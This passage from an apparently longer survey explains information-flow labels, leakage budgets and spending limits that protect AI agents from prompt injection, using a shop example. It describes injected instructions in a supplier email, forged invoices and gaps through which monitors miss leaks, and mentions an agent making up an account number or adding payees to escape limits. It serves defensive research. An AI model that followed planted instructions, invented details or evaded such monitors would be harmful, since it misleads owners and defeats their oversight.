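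By default, the released version also hides untrusted results from the main model, as in the original design. A riskier default treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label the tool. In the shop, an unlabelled mail tool would give a stranger's email the same level of trust as the owner's instructions. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

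Labels are also of limited use if each product keeps its own, so Microsoft has worked with GitHub on passing them through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In the trial version, GitHub's server labels material from public projects as public and untrusted, and material from private projects as private and trusted. A rule for a chat tool can look up a channel's current members and ask the user for approval if any of them isn't allowed to read the message.

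### Labels that list destinations

A list of readers does not always capture what the owner wants. The owner is allowed to read the customer list on the shop's screen but might not want the agent to save a copy in an online folder, even one that only the owner can open. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels each value with the places it may still be sent, which can be as specific as one folder or one group of web addresses.

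When a tool t computes y from inputs x₁ to x<sub>k</sub>, the new set of permitted destinations is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(x<sub>k</sub>),

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's results may ever be allowed. Before a value leaves, the monitor checks that the destination is in the set of everything that contributed to it. Text already in the model's conversation counts as a contributor, because the monitor cannot tell which parts the model used.

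Suppose the customer list may go to the owner's screen and the shop's own files, while a supplier's price list may also go to the supplier by email. A summary of both gets the intersection of their permitted destinations, so it may go to the screen or the files but not to the supplier. Intersection can only remove destinations, so however often the agent summarises, reformats or merges data, the result may not go anywhere that one of its sources could not. Jiang and colleagues prove this for flows that the monitor can see, as long as nobody deliberately grants an exception. Like explicit secrecy, the guarantee does not cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices.

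ChainCaps was tested on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones with five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Depending on the model, between 25% and 68% of attacks succeeded without ChainCaps, compared with at most 4.8% when it was in use. Agents using it still completed 96 to 100% of the ordinary tasks. Most of the remaining attacks moved data by routes the monitor could not fully observe, such as a script that the agent wrote and ran later.

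Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks and found that ChainCaps blocked about three times as many as a simplified stand-in for FIDES. The stand-in gave each value a single level of secrecy, whereas FIDES can use lists of readers, so the result is weak evidence of how FIDES itself would perform.

The results depended heavily on the files that describe each tool's sources and destinations. In a separate test, when experts wrote the descriptions, ChainCaps blocked every attack and the agents completed all the ordinary tasks. When people wrote them by following a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks. With naive descriptions, it blocked 27.3%, and the agents completed half of the ordinary tasks.

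## Where do labels fail when a language model handles the data?

In an ordinary program, the code shows which inputs go into each result, so a monitor can copy their labels to it. A language model's output may depend on any part of its conversation, and its code doesn't show which parts. The monitor must either assume that every input mattered, which blocks useful work, or estimate which ones did, which can weaken the guarantee. Even perfect tracking would not show whether a statement is true, because labels record only sources and permitted readers.

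### Label creep

Once the shop's agent has loaded the customer list, conservative tracking gives the list's label to everything the agent writes for the rest of the conversation. Even a question to a supplier about opening hours becomes confidential. This problem is called label creep. Labels only become more restrictive, so the agent can do less and less as the task goes on.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how labels spread among several agents, without using a language model. The simulation generates random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, divides the calls among agents and marks some calls as sources of sensitive data. An agent that receives a sensitive label keeps it and passes it on with its results. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran while the agent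 carried one, because a monitor might block these calls.

Labels spread least when agents could send results directly to the agents that needed them. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points. Using more agents reduced the share, and so did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. The shop could have one agent handle complaints and a second agent, which never sees the customer list, order stock.

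However, the number of channels to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents, and many calls were affected even in the best layout. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agent systems also need declassification, which means deliberately relaxing a secrecy label.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

A monitor that estimates which inputs affected the model's answer can use that estimate in two ways. It can hide the other inputs and have the model answer again without them, or it can keep the original answer and drop the labels of inputs that seem irrelevant. A wrong estimate has different consequences in each case.

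Siddiqui and colleagues propose a method called permissive propagation. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method finds the messages that influenced an answer, hides the rest, and generates the answer again. The new answer is about as useful as the original and can carry a more permissive label. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the search takes 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six label levels.

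Their own system, RTBAS, replaces the search with a single screening step:

1. A screener selects the parts of the conversation that matter for the next action. It is either a second language model or a small network trained on attention scores, which measure how strongly each piece of text affects the output.
2. RTBAS joins the labels of the selected parts.
3. It masks everything that the joined label does not cover, and the agent chooses its next call from what remains.
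4. If the joined label breaks the tool's rule, RTBAS asks the user before running the call.

If the screener wrongly masks the customer list, the agent cannot see it and so cannot copy from it. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that the screener's mistakes make the agent less useful but not less secure. This is true of the contents of the masked text, but the screener has read the whole conversation, so its choice of what to mask can still depend on a secret or on an attacker's text.

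On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its rules. Without attacks, the agent's task success fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. Results were much worse on the Slack tasks, where success fell to 22% and 33%. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on text from outside websites, and the test skipped any call that needed a user's confirmation. Screening also roughly doubled the running time of the banking tasks.

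*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the model's answer and drops labels from it. The tool measures how strongly the model attended to each input while writing the answer, and a trained classifier turns these measurements into a score for each input. If an input scores below a threshold, the tool removes that input's labels from the answer.

To set the threshold, the researchers use calls for which they know which inputs mattered. Suppose they have 999 independent groups of such calls and draw one input that mattered from each. They set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If a new call comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most

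10 / 1,000 = 1%.

In tests on calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects, the tool missed about 1% of the inputs that mattered and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack bypassed the rule against untrusted influence.

Conservative tracking never misses an influence that passes through the model. The calibrated version allows one miss in 100 on average, with no guarantee for any particular call, and a single miss could be enough to leak the customer list. The average also holds only if new calls resemble the calibration calls, and an attacker can write text that makes them differ.

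Xu and colleagues also prove that a weak signal cannot show that an input had no influence. A model may give almost no attention to an input even though a different value there would have reversed the answer. Sensitivity measures have a similar problem. *GIF* (2026) estimates a passage's influence from how much small changes to it would shift the model's output probabilities. If an email makes the model almost certain of the answer to a yes-or-no question, small changes to the email barely affect the probabilities, even though the opposite email would have reversed the answer. Testing for influence by deleting inputs fails when content is duplicated. If two emails give the same account number, removing just one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

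### Influence without copied text

Some trackers look for text that reappears in a later tool call. They can miss information that a model paraphrases, even if the paraphrase isn't meant to hide anything. They can also miss an email's influence on which tool the model uses, because the model can follow the email's advice without repeating any of its words.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which searches the records of completed runs for such influence. It first looks for exact or partial copies, then for passages with similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if neutral text had replaced the suspect source.

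The test set, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, outside content influences a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. A baseline modelled on FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. The table shows how the results depended on the evidence left behind:

| Evidence of influence | Cases | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the baseline |
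|---|---|---|---|
| A marker added to the source reappears | 15 | 100% | 60% |
| Some of the wording reappears | 45 | 100% | 80% |
| Only the meaning reappears | 85 | 88.2% | 47.1% |
| One passage of a long document reappears | 15 | 100% | 40% |
| Only the choice of action changes | 40 | 92.5% | 42.5% |

The baseline in this comparison differs from the real FIDES, which labels each answer with everything in the conversation and so would mark a paraphrase or a changed choice of tool as untrusted within a session. The baseline relied on known paths between tools and raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, so many of its misses probably reflect its setup rather than flaws in FIDES. Its false alarms do illustrate a weakness of conservative labels, which cannot distinguish text that the model used from text that it only read.

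NeuroTaint also analyzes a run only after it ends, so it can help the shop's owner trace a leak but not prevent one. Its main results come from agents running GPT-4.1 mini. When the agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 instead, the share of cases it found fell to 54.7%, partly because the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sensitive call.

### Memory across sessions

An agent with persistent memory can save a stranger's claim in one session and act on it in a later one. If the monitor keeps labels only for the length of a session, the saved claim comes back without its label and looks like the agent's own knowledge. To prevent this, NeuroTaint stores each label with its data, but it still missed three of the ten cases of influence in Mem0, a framework for agent memory. *SPA* (2026) carries labels from one user request to the next and checks each new plan against them before the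 plan runs.

Data can also return through an outside service. Suppose the agent gives a customer's address to a courier and later downloads a delivery report that contains it. A monitor that labels the report only by its source will treat the address as the courier's information.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a log of which private items the agent has disclosed and to whom. The paper's system, GAAP, treats anything a service returns as possibly containing whatever the user has previously shared with that service. The delivery report would therefore inherit the address's label. GAAP blocked every disclosure attack in its tests and lowered task success by up to 10%. It protects only secrecy, so a false note in memory could still lead the agent to place a bad order.

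### Choices and refusals

Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an agent's choice of action reveals, and the monitor's decisions can leak more. If the monitor refuses an agent's request for a salary record, no salary data enters the conversation, so there is nothing to label. But a reply of "access denied" instead of "not found" reveals that the record exists, and the agent can disclose this in a later email.

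*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) proposes recording each refusal as an event and treating the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. This is deliberately overcautious, because the monitor cannot see whether the refusal affected the model's choice. In a small test, the prototype stopped all three attacks and a simpler tracker missed all three, but only one of the attacks involved a refusal. The refusal stays in the conversation after the next call, so a later action could depend on it without a recorded link. The paper does not claim to prevent every leak through the model's choices.

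An agent can also reveal data by what it leaves unchanged. If someone asks it to tidy a document that mixes real and invented facts about a customer, its corrections may show which facts are real, even if it writes nothing confidential. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., 2026) found that agents often failed to recognise that such requests were asking for information, so instructions to seek consent first had no effect.

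The FlowSeal defence intercepts every call that writes or shares data, however the agent interprets the task. A separate language model, which does not see the conversation, compares the proposed output with the protected records, so the comparison still depends on a model's judgement. In a test with live Gmail and Notion services, the rate of leaks by omission was 34.7% with a prompt-based defence and zero with FlowSeal. Across all the tests, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of the protected items. Agents completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best alternative.

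### False content in a permitted flow

Suppose a supplier emails the shop about a price rise, and the email contains hidden instructions for any assistant to report that prices have not changed. When the owner asks for a summary, an isolated model reads the email and writes a false summary. The monitor labels it as untrusted and readable by the owner, so showing it to the owner passes every check. If the owner then places an order expecting the old price, the shop loses money even though no forbidden flow occurred.

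Blocking untrusted text from the owner's screen would prevent this, but the agent could then no longer summarise outsiders' mail. *SPA* applies its label rules to each item it displays and removes only those that fail. This preserves more of the useful output but does not correct false statements. Displaying the source beside the summary would at least let the owner check the original.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests giving more trust to documents with a verified origin, such as signed technical documentation. A signature would expose someone impersonating the supplier, but it would not help if the supplier itself had written the hidden text. The shop needs to check prices and account numbers against an independent record, such as a signed contract or the account details already on file.

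### Writing the rules and approving exceptions

All these systems depend on people to supply labels and rules. In RTBAS, developers must label the data each tool returns and set a rule for each tool. In one AgentDojo case, the user's own text contained a possible injection, which RTBAS did not track because it had labelled that text as trusted.

GAAP asks the user for each permission when it is first needed. The first time the shop's agent tries to send a customer's address to the courier, GAAP asks whether the courier may have it, then applies the saved answer to later deliveries. This reduces repeated questions, but a careless "yes" stays in effect until the user changes it. Someone must still describe who receives the data in each tool call, and Stanley and colleagues hope a public library of these descriptions will develop.

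Asking people for approval also works less well the more often they are asked. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most of these requests may be harmless, but a person who has approved dozens of harmless commands may not notice a dangerous one.

### Tracking data through a shell

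A shell runs text commands on a computer. Agents find it useful because one command can search files, convert documents or start a program. For the same reason, a monitor cannot reliably determine from a command's text what will happen to the data. A short command may run a script that opens many files and contacts several websites.

Flowsh, the system that Kim and colleagues built, watches what a command does instead of trying to predict it:

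1. It runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the command can reach only monitored files and network connections.
2. It gives the command a single label, which starts as the label of the agent's conversation. A monitor in the operating system adds the label of every file the command opens, and a network proxy adds the label of every site it contacts.
3. It checks each network request before sending it. This includes requests that only fetch a page, because the web address itself can carry data.
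4. It holds file changes in a temporary layer and checks them when the command finishes. If any change breaks a rule, the user must accept or reject all of them together.
5. It stores the final label with each changed file, so the label is still there in later sessions.

If F is the set of files opened and E the set of sites contacted, the command's label is

label(command) = label(conversation) ⊔ labels of F ⊔ labels of E,

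plus the labels of any variables in the command.

Suppose the shop's agent runs a script that downloads a supplier's prices, opens the customer list and then contacts the supplier's site again. The proxy allows the first request but blocks the second, because by then the label is (untrusted, {owner}). The script can still save its results in the shop's working folder, where they keep this label.

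Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and 19 attacks, running each three times. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker takes full control of the model's output as soon as the model reads the planted text. The table compares Flowsh with three fixed sandboxes and with a simple label system that treats all shell output as untrusted and confidential:

| Defence | Tasks completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approvals | Successful attacks, no approvals |
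|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Simple labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh triggered 5.8 times fewer approval requests than the permissive sandbox. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 technical tasks, it triggered 22.5 times fewer. It completed 67.8% of those tasks with approvals and 61.8% without, while the permissive sandbox completed about 78% either way.

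Label creep accounts for much of the lost work. With no one to approve exceptions, Flowsh completed all 18 runs of office tasks that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Its tracking is coarse. It counts a file as an input even if the command opens the file without reading it, and it gives everything from one website the same label.

The rules in the test also allow a command to send confidential data anywhere if nothing untrusted has influenced the command. The rules therefore stop an outsider from stealing the customer list, but they don't stop the agent from leaking it by mistake. An owner can remove this exception, but doing so leads to more approval requests.

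Each shell call in Flowsh took 412 to 982 milliseconds, compared with 61 to 78 in the permissive sandbox. Whole tasks took 17 to 34% longer and used 17 to 55% more tokens. Flowsh also ends every process when the command that started it finishes, so a server cannot keep running in the background. This caused 21 of Flowsh's 86 failures on Terminal-Bench when approvals were available.

The results with approvals assume that the approver rejects every call an attack has influenced and accepts all others. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request for approval was about the attack, so harmless requests would not have tired the approver beforehand. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether real people would make the right decision.

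## Can leaked information be given a budget?

Because of label creep, a monitor can block a one-word reply to a supplier just as it would block a copy of the whole customer list. A more flexible rule would allow small disclosures but limit their total, as the spending cap does for money. This limit needs a unit of measurement. Quantitative information flow, the study of how much a program's outputs reveal about its secrets, uses the bit.

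### Counting in bits

If an outsider sees only which of N possible messages the agent sends, the choice reveals at most log₂ N bits. A reply chosen from a menu of 256 therefore reveals at most 8 bits, however much the agent read before choosing. The selective agent's Friday email reveals at most 1 bit, because the agent either sends it or doesn't.

Suppose the secret is the four-digit PIN of the shop's bank card. There are 10,000 possibilities, and log₂ 10,000 is about 13.29. Someone who asks "Is it 5000 or higher?" and keeps halving the remaining range can learn the whole PIN from at most 14 one-word replies. Fourteen are enough because 2¹⁴ = 16,384 exceeds 10,000, whereas 2¹³ is only 8,192.

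Badly chosen questions reveal much less. The answer to "Is it 4821?" is almost always no, which rules out one candidate in 10,000. On average, that answer carries about 0.0015 bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the standard formula for this average, called mutual information:

I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret S before anyone sees the output Y, and H(S | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after. To calculate these, a monitor would have to know how likely the outsider thinks each secret is. Counting the possible answers is easier, but it gives a charge of 1 bit for either question.

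### A running total without conservation

Information is not conserved, because the shop still has the PIN after the agent tells it to a supplier. Telling the same supplier again reveals nothing new.

A monitor can still keep an upper bound as a running total. If the agent chooses its first reply from N₁ options, its second from N₂ and so on, there are at most N₁ × N₂ × … × N<sub>k</sub> possible sequences, and

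log₂ (N₁ × N₂ × … × N<sub>k</sub>) = log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂ + … + log₂ N<sub>k</sub>.

The sum of the charges is never less than what the replies reveal, but it can be more. Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* gives an example in which a program reveals the last bit of a hidden number on its first run and the last two bits on its second. The charges add up to 3 bits, although the user has learned only 2. An exact total would require updating the probability of every possible value after each run.

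The owner can't reconcile this total either, because there is no record, like a bank statement, of what the suppliers know. But a limit on the charges, like the spending limit, is a safety property that a monitor can enforce exactly, and it implies a limit on the leak.

The data-processing inequality makes the accounting easier. If a secret S affects a message M, and other people produce some output E using only M, then

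I(S; E) ≤ I(S; M).

Processing a message cannot add information about the secret, so the monitor only has to measure the narrowest point the message passes through. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Amazon system for running agents, applies this to a pair of agents. One agent can read a project's private source code but has no network access. It mails questions to a second agent, which can search the web but cannot read the code. If the private agent's mail comes to a fixed k bytes in total, the second agent can reveal at most 8k bits about the code, however many searches it runs. The length has to be fixed because a variable length could carry information. The timing and number of letters, and any files the agents share, must also be counted or ruled out.

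Clarkson and Schneider also found a relation that does look like a conservation law. It concerns declassifiers, programs that reveal part of a secret and suppress the rest. Schneider, in *Science of Security*, states it as

leakage + suppression = constant.

If the agent reveals the first digit of the PIN, it leaks log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits and suppresses log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97, which add up to the original 13.29. The constant is one recipient's initial uncertainty about one secret, so a second supplier also starts with 13.29 bits. The law also means that a recipient who needs 5 bits about a secret cannot get them within a 4-bit leakage budget, however the agent words its message.

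### Two ledgers for secrets

Eisenach and colleagues outline a ledger that keeps a separate account for each kind of secret, such as payroll or personal data. It is a design that the current version of L3M does not include, so it has no measured cost. For each kind K, the ledger counts the bytes of K that an agent has read, ingress[K], and the bytes it has sent while carrying K's label, egress[K]. The bound is

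leak(K) ≤ min(ingress[K], egress[K]).

Every outgoing message counts in full against every label the agent carries, because any part of the text could encode a secret. Suppose the shop's agent reads a 64-byte customer record and sends two 50-byte emails. The bound on the leak is the smaller of the total bytes read and the total bytes sent, or min(64, 100) = 64 bytes. Taking the minimum for each email separately would give 50 + 50 = 100 bytes, which is more than the agent read.

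Saved files keep their charges, which the ledger ties to a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If somebody swaps the contents, the hash no longer matches, and the ledger charges the next reader for the full size of the file as non-public data.

This bound is useful for large secrets. An agent that has read a 20,000-byte customer list and sent 100 bytes cannot have leaked most of it. But a four-digit PIN fits into two bytes, so almost any email could contain all of it. For short secrets, the design replaces free text with a menu. A helper without access to the secret draws up the options, and the private agent returns the number of one of them. With 256 options, the answer is one byte. A recipient who gets one guess after seeing the answer can choose from at most 256 of the 10,000 possible PINs, so the chance of guessing a random PIN is at most 2.56%. The helper must already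 understand the options, because any secret details that the private agent adds to them count as ordinary text.

Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, built and tested a leakage ledger for people who use a cloud model to answer questions about private documents. A small model on the user's computer reads the document. The larger cloud model sees only a version that the user has approved, such as the question alone, and the answer as it grows. The system, called ADLER, chooses each token as follows:

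1. The cloud model supplies probabilities for the next token, from which ADLER builds a public reference p.
2. ADLER shifts these probabilities towards the tokens that the private document supports, which gives a new distribution μ.
3. The ledger charges for the size of the shift, Σ μ(x) ln(μ(x) / p(x)), summed over all tokens x.
4. The user's computer draws a token from μ.

The budget is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If the public reference gives "yes" and "no" 50% each and the user's bank balance raises "yes" to 90%, the token uses 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37 nats of the budget. ADLER calculates this amount before it releases the token, so it can reduce the shift from the public reference to fit the remaining budget. Once the budget runs out, the rest of the answer follows the public reference. Budgets add up across answers about the same document.

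Yuan and colleagues tested ADLER on school mathematics problems, hiding all the numbers from the cloud model. These are the results of a single run with the smaller of two local models:

| Budget per answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 16 nats | 1.3% |
| 32 nats | 6.0% |
| 64 nats | 49.0% |
| No limit | 75.3% |

The worked solutions use the hidden numbers throughout, so an answer without a limit leaked 71 nats on average. Short answers to questions about documents leaked less, with a median of 10 nats, and a 16-nat limit had little effect on their quality.

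A method that leaks nothing solved 69.1% of the mathematics problems, more than ADLER did with 64 nats. The cloud model saw each problem with its numbers hidden and wrote a program to solve it, which the user's computer then ran offline on the original numbers. When a task can be split this way, splitting it works better than setting a tight leakage budget.

### Where the count breaks down

Bits measure how far a message narrows down the possibilities, not how much damage it does. Suppose the owner is secretly negotiating to sell the shop. A one-bit answer to "Is the shop for sale?" might lead a supplier to demand payment in advance, while thousands of bits from an old price list might do no harm.

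An owner can instead start from the chance of a correct guess that they would tolerate. For a secret with m equally likely values, Yuan and colleagues show that keeping this chance at or below r requires a budget of at most

r ln(rm) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)m / (m − 1)) nats.

Limiting the chance of guessing a yes-or-no secret to 60% requires a budget of about 0.02 nats. For a six-digit code and a chance of one in a thousand, the budget is 0.006 nats. A budget of 4 nats allows a 34% chance of guessing the code, because the charge is an average, so an answer can reveal the whole code about a third of the time. A budget of 16 nats guarantees nothing, since the code contains only 13.8 nats. ADLER did not reveal the code in any of 48 answers to direct questions under either budget, but no guarantee supports the 16-nat result.

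Worst-case charges also use up a budget quickly. Fourteen wrong guesses at the PIN exhaust a 14-bit budget but leave 9,986 candidates. A 200-character email uses 1,600 bits at one byte per character, even if it only confirms an order. Eisenach and colleagues suggest charging for the compressed length, so that stock phrases use little of the budget. *GIF* goes further by having a monitor intervene only when the estimated flow is large. That estimate can miss an influence, so unlike the worst-case charge, it isn't an upper bound on the flow.

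Recipients can pool what they learn, so each secret needs one total budget shared by everyone who might do so. Suppose the monitor instead gives each supplier a separate 7-bit budget. One supplier could learn the first two digits of the PIN and another the last two, since each pair has 100 possible values and 7 bits can distinguish 128, and together they would have the whole PIN. The shared total also can't reset every week, because suppliers remember what they learned, so it should reset only when the PIN changes.

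The bound holds only if the monitor counts every channel through which information can leak. Yuan and colleagues showed this with speculative decoding, a method in which a small model drafts the next few words and a large one accepts or rejects them. They hid a six-digit code in documents and let a local model that could read them send its drafts to the cloud. The code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts. A ledger that counted only the answers would have recorded no leak. With ADLER, which sends no such drafts, the code never reached the cloud outside the answer. ADLER's guarantee does not cover timing, which can also depend on the private document.

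### Limiting an attacker's influence

Clarkson and Schneider define contamination as the amount of information about untrusted inputs that reaches trusted outputs. They calculate it with the formula for leakage, replacing "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted".

Eisenach and colleagues give a simple case. An agent that sorts bug reports passes each one, unread, to a helper that has no permissions, and a program reduces the helper's reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". An attacker who hijacks the helper can affect only which of the three words comes back, so each report can convey at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to the agent, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more.

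FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, builds this idea into its labels. Each label includes a type, and the types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no answer through a choice from a fixed list to free text. A rule can then allow a payment that depends on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but refuse one that depends on free text. With all label checks off, the machinery for hiding and inspecting data lowered task completion by 6.3% compared with a basic agent, though this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the types. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't show whether the agent has read one such answer or fourteen.

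*Trident* (2026) does keep a total. As in FIDES, its planner can question an isolated model about untrusted text, while a third model writes the task's rules from trusted inputs alone. A monitor charges each answer to an influence budget, β:

| Question | Charge in bits |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 |
| Which of k categories? | log₂ k |
| Which of n candidates, or none? | log₂ (n + 1) |
| How many, up to N? | log₂ (N + 1) |
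| Extract or write some text | 0, because the planner never sees it |

A second budget, σ, covers feedback. A reply that a call succeeded or failed uses one bit of σ if the reply could depend on hidden data, and the monitor reserves that bit before it checks the call.

Suppose the shop's agent asks whether an email contains an invoice and which of three known suppliers sent it. The answers use 1 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.58 bits of the budget, because there are six possible pairs of answers. *Trident* proves that, with the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's decisions held fixed, an attacker can select among at most 2<sup>β+σ</sup> courses of action. If both budgets are zero, the attacker cannot change the agent's actions, although text that the planner never sees can still vary. The planner can also act on answers counted against the budget without tainting everything it does next,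 so Trident avoids label creep in planning.

The researchers tested Trident on 45 tasks, nearly all of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. They chose older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the newest ones resist the kinds of attack tested. The median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even the low ends of these ranges add up to 24 bits, enough to choose among about 17 million courses of action.

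In the main tests, the budgets were too high to stop anything. When the user approved every request, attacks succeeded in at most 4.8% of runs, compared with 12.9% to 68.1% for an unprotected agent. The improvement came from hiding untrusted text and from the rules on tool calls. To estimate the effect of tighter budgets, the researchers replayed the recorded runs with both budgets capped at 32 bits. With GPT-4.1, successful attacks fell from 4.1% to 3.1% of runs, and completed tasks fell from 54.2% to 49.0%. With the other models, the cap reduced completed tasks by 8 to 15 percentage points. An agent that could see its budget running low might have planned differently. Trident also costs 10 to 24 cents per task, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 cents without protection.

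Here too, a single bit can be enough to cause the whole harm. If the agent asks "Has the shop already paid this invoice?" and a forged email makes the answer "no", the shop may pay twice. The budget limits how many courses of action the attacker can choose from, but the rules on tool calls must still exclude the harmful ones. The budget also does not count text that the planner never sees, so an attacker can inflate the amount on an invoice without using any of the budget. Trident therefore needs a separate cap on payments.

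An answer can be wrong even when untrusted input has zero influence on it. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that scrambles a trusted value with random noise. It has no untrusted input, so there is no contamination, but the correct value is lost. Similarly, the model that reads the shop's mail can misread a genuine invoice without any attacker. In a sample of 48 failed Trident runs, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool in 27. In another 18, the reading model answered incorrectly or the planner stopped too early.

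## Which harms does each kind of rule bound, and which does neither?

The shop's agent could delete the stock ledger or lie to a supplier without spending money or revealing a secret, so neither a budget nor a label would stop it. An owner can use two tests to check whether either kind of rule would limit a particular harm.

### Two tests

The test for totals is whether the harm comes in units that add up and that nobody can copy. Dollars and boxes do. If action i can do at most h<sub>i</sub> of harm, and the monitor knows h<sub>i</sub> before the action runs, the monitor can refuse any action that would take the sum above a limit H:

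h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> + … + h<sub>n</sub> ≤ H.

A budget can limit a harm only if the harm itself adds up, not just the number of actions. Zhu and Wang allow budgets for things other than money, such as a cap of 20 changes that an agent may make to a live system. A monitor can enforce that cap exactly, but the cap does not limit the damage, because one change might fix a spelling mistake and another might erase a whole table.

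An information-flow rule can prevent harms that depend on where data came from or who receives it. To test for this, the owner can imagine the same action with every input coming from a trusted source and every recipient permitted to read the data, then check whether the harm disappears. Emailing the customer list to an outsider passes this test, because the same email would be harmless if it went to the owner. A lie to a supplier fails it, because the lie does harm even though the supplier is allowed to read the email.

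| Harm | Adds up, and nobody can copy it? | Depends on source or recipient? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overspending | Yes | No | A budget |
| Excess compute | Yes | No | A budget |
| Lost stock | Yes | No | A stock ledger and a physical count, which reveal the loss afterwards |
| Disclosure | No | Yes, on the recipient | A secrecy rule |
| Payment to a substituted payee | Yes | Yes, on the source of the account details | A budget limits the amount, and a trusted-source rule can prevent the payment |
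| Binding commitment | Yes, if it has a maximum cost | Only if an outsider prompted it | A budget that counts promises as well as payments |
| Deletion | No | Only if an outsider prompted it | Permissions and backups |
| False statement | No | Only if an outsider supplied it | Permissions and review |

### A permitted amount to the wrong account

Suppose the shop owes a supplier 80 dollars for 20 boxes of paper bags, and an attacker emails a copy of the invoice with a different account number. The agent has already spent 120 dollars this week. After it pays the attacker's account, the budget shows 200 dollars spent and 300 remaining, which add up to the budgeted 500. The ledger shows 80 dollars less in the bank and 80 dollars less owed. The order, the delivery receipt and the invoice agree. Every check on totals passes, but the shop still owes the real supplier 80 dollars.

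The budget limits the loss to 500 dollars a week, so the attacker could take up to 2,000 dollars if the supplier waits four weeks before complaining. The trusted-source rule would prevent the payment because the account number came from an outsider's email.

A label alone is not enough, because the model can also make up an account number, as Claude did in Project Vend. If the model had read only trusted text, a system like FIDES would label the invented number as trusted. Comparing the number with the supplier's stored account would catch the error, but the stored accounts then need protection. If the agent can update them from an email, an attacker can send a false number that will pass the check on the next payment. Only the owner should be able to change the stored accounts, after calling the supplier on a phone number already on file.

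An agent can also get around separate limits for each supplier by adding suppliers. A limit of 100 dollars a week for each of five suppliers caps the total at 500 dollars, but adding 15 invented suppliers raises that cap to 2,000. Dakota, a payment service that lets agents pay within preset limits, therefore allows a new payee only if the rule also limits total spending. It treats replacing one payee with another as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

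### Promises that exceed the cash limit

A cash limit counts money only when it leaves the account. Suppose the agent signs a contract to buy bags for 60 dollars a week for a year. Signing commits the shop to paying 52 × 60 = 3,120 dollars, but no money moves at that point, and each later payment fits within the weekly limit of 500 dollars.

To catch this, the monitor has to book the full amount when the agent makes the promise:

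spent + promised + cost of the new promise ≤ limit.

When an instalment falls due, the monitor moves 60 dollars from "promised" to "spent", and the total stays the same. The promised money is in effect reserved for a year. A 500-dollar limit would rule out the contract, so an owner who wants such contracts needs a separate, higher limit for open commitments.

The choice of period matters here too. Dakota counts a scheduled payment before the money moves, but counts it against the budget for the period when the payment falls due. With weekly periods, the contract would use only 60 dollars of each week's budget, so an owner who wants to limit the shop's total commitments needs a longer period.

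Some promises have no maximum cost. A contract might renew automatically, or require the shop to cover any losses the supplier suffers. The monitor then has no amount to reserve and should refer the contract to the owner.

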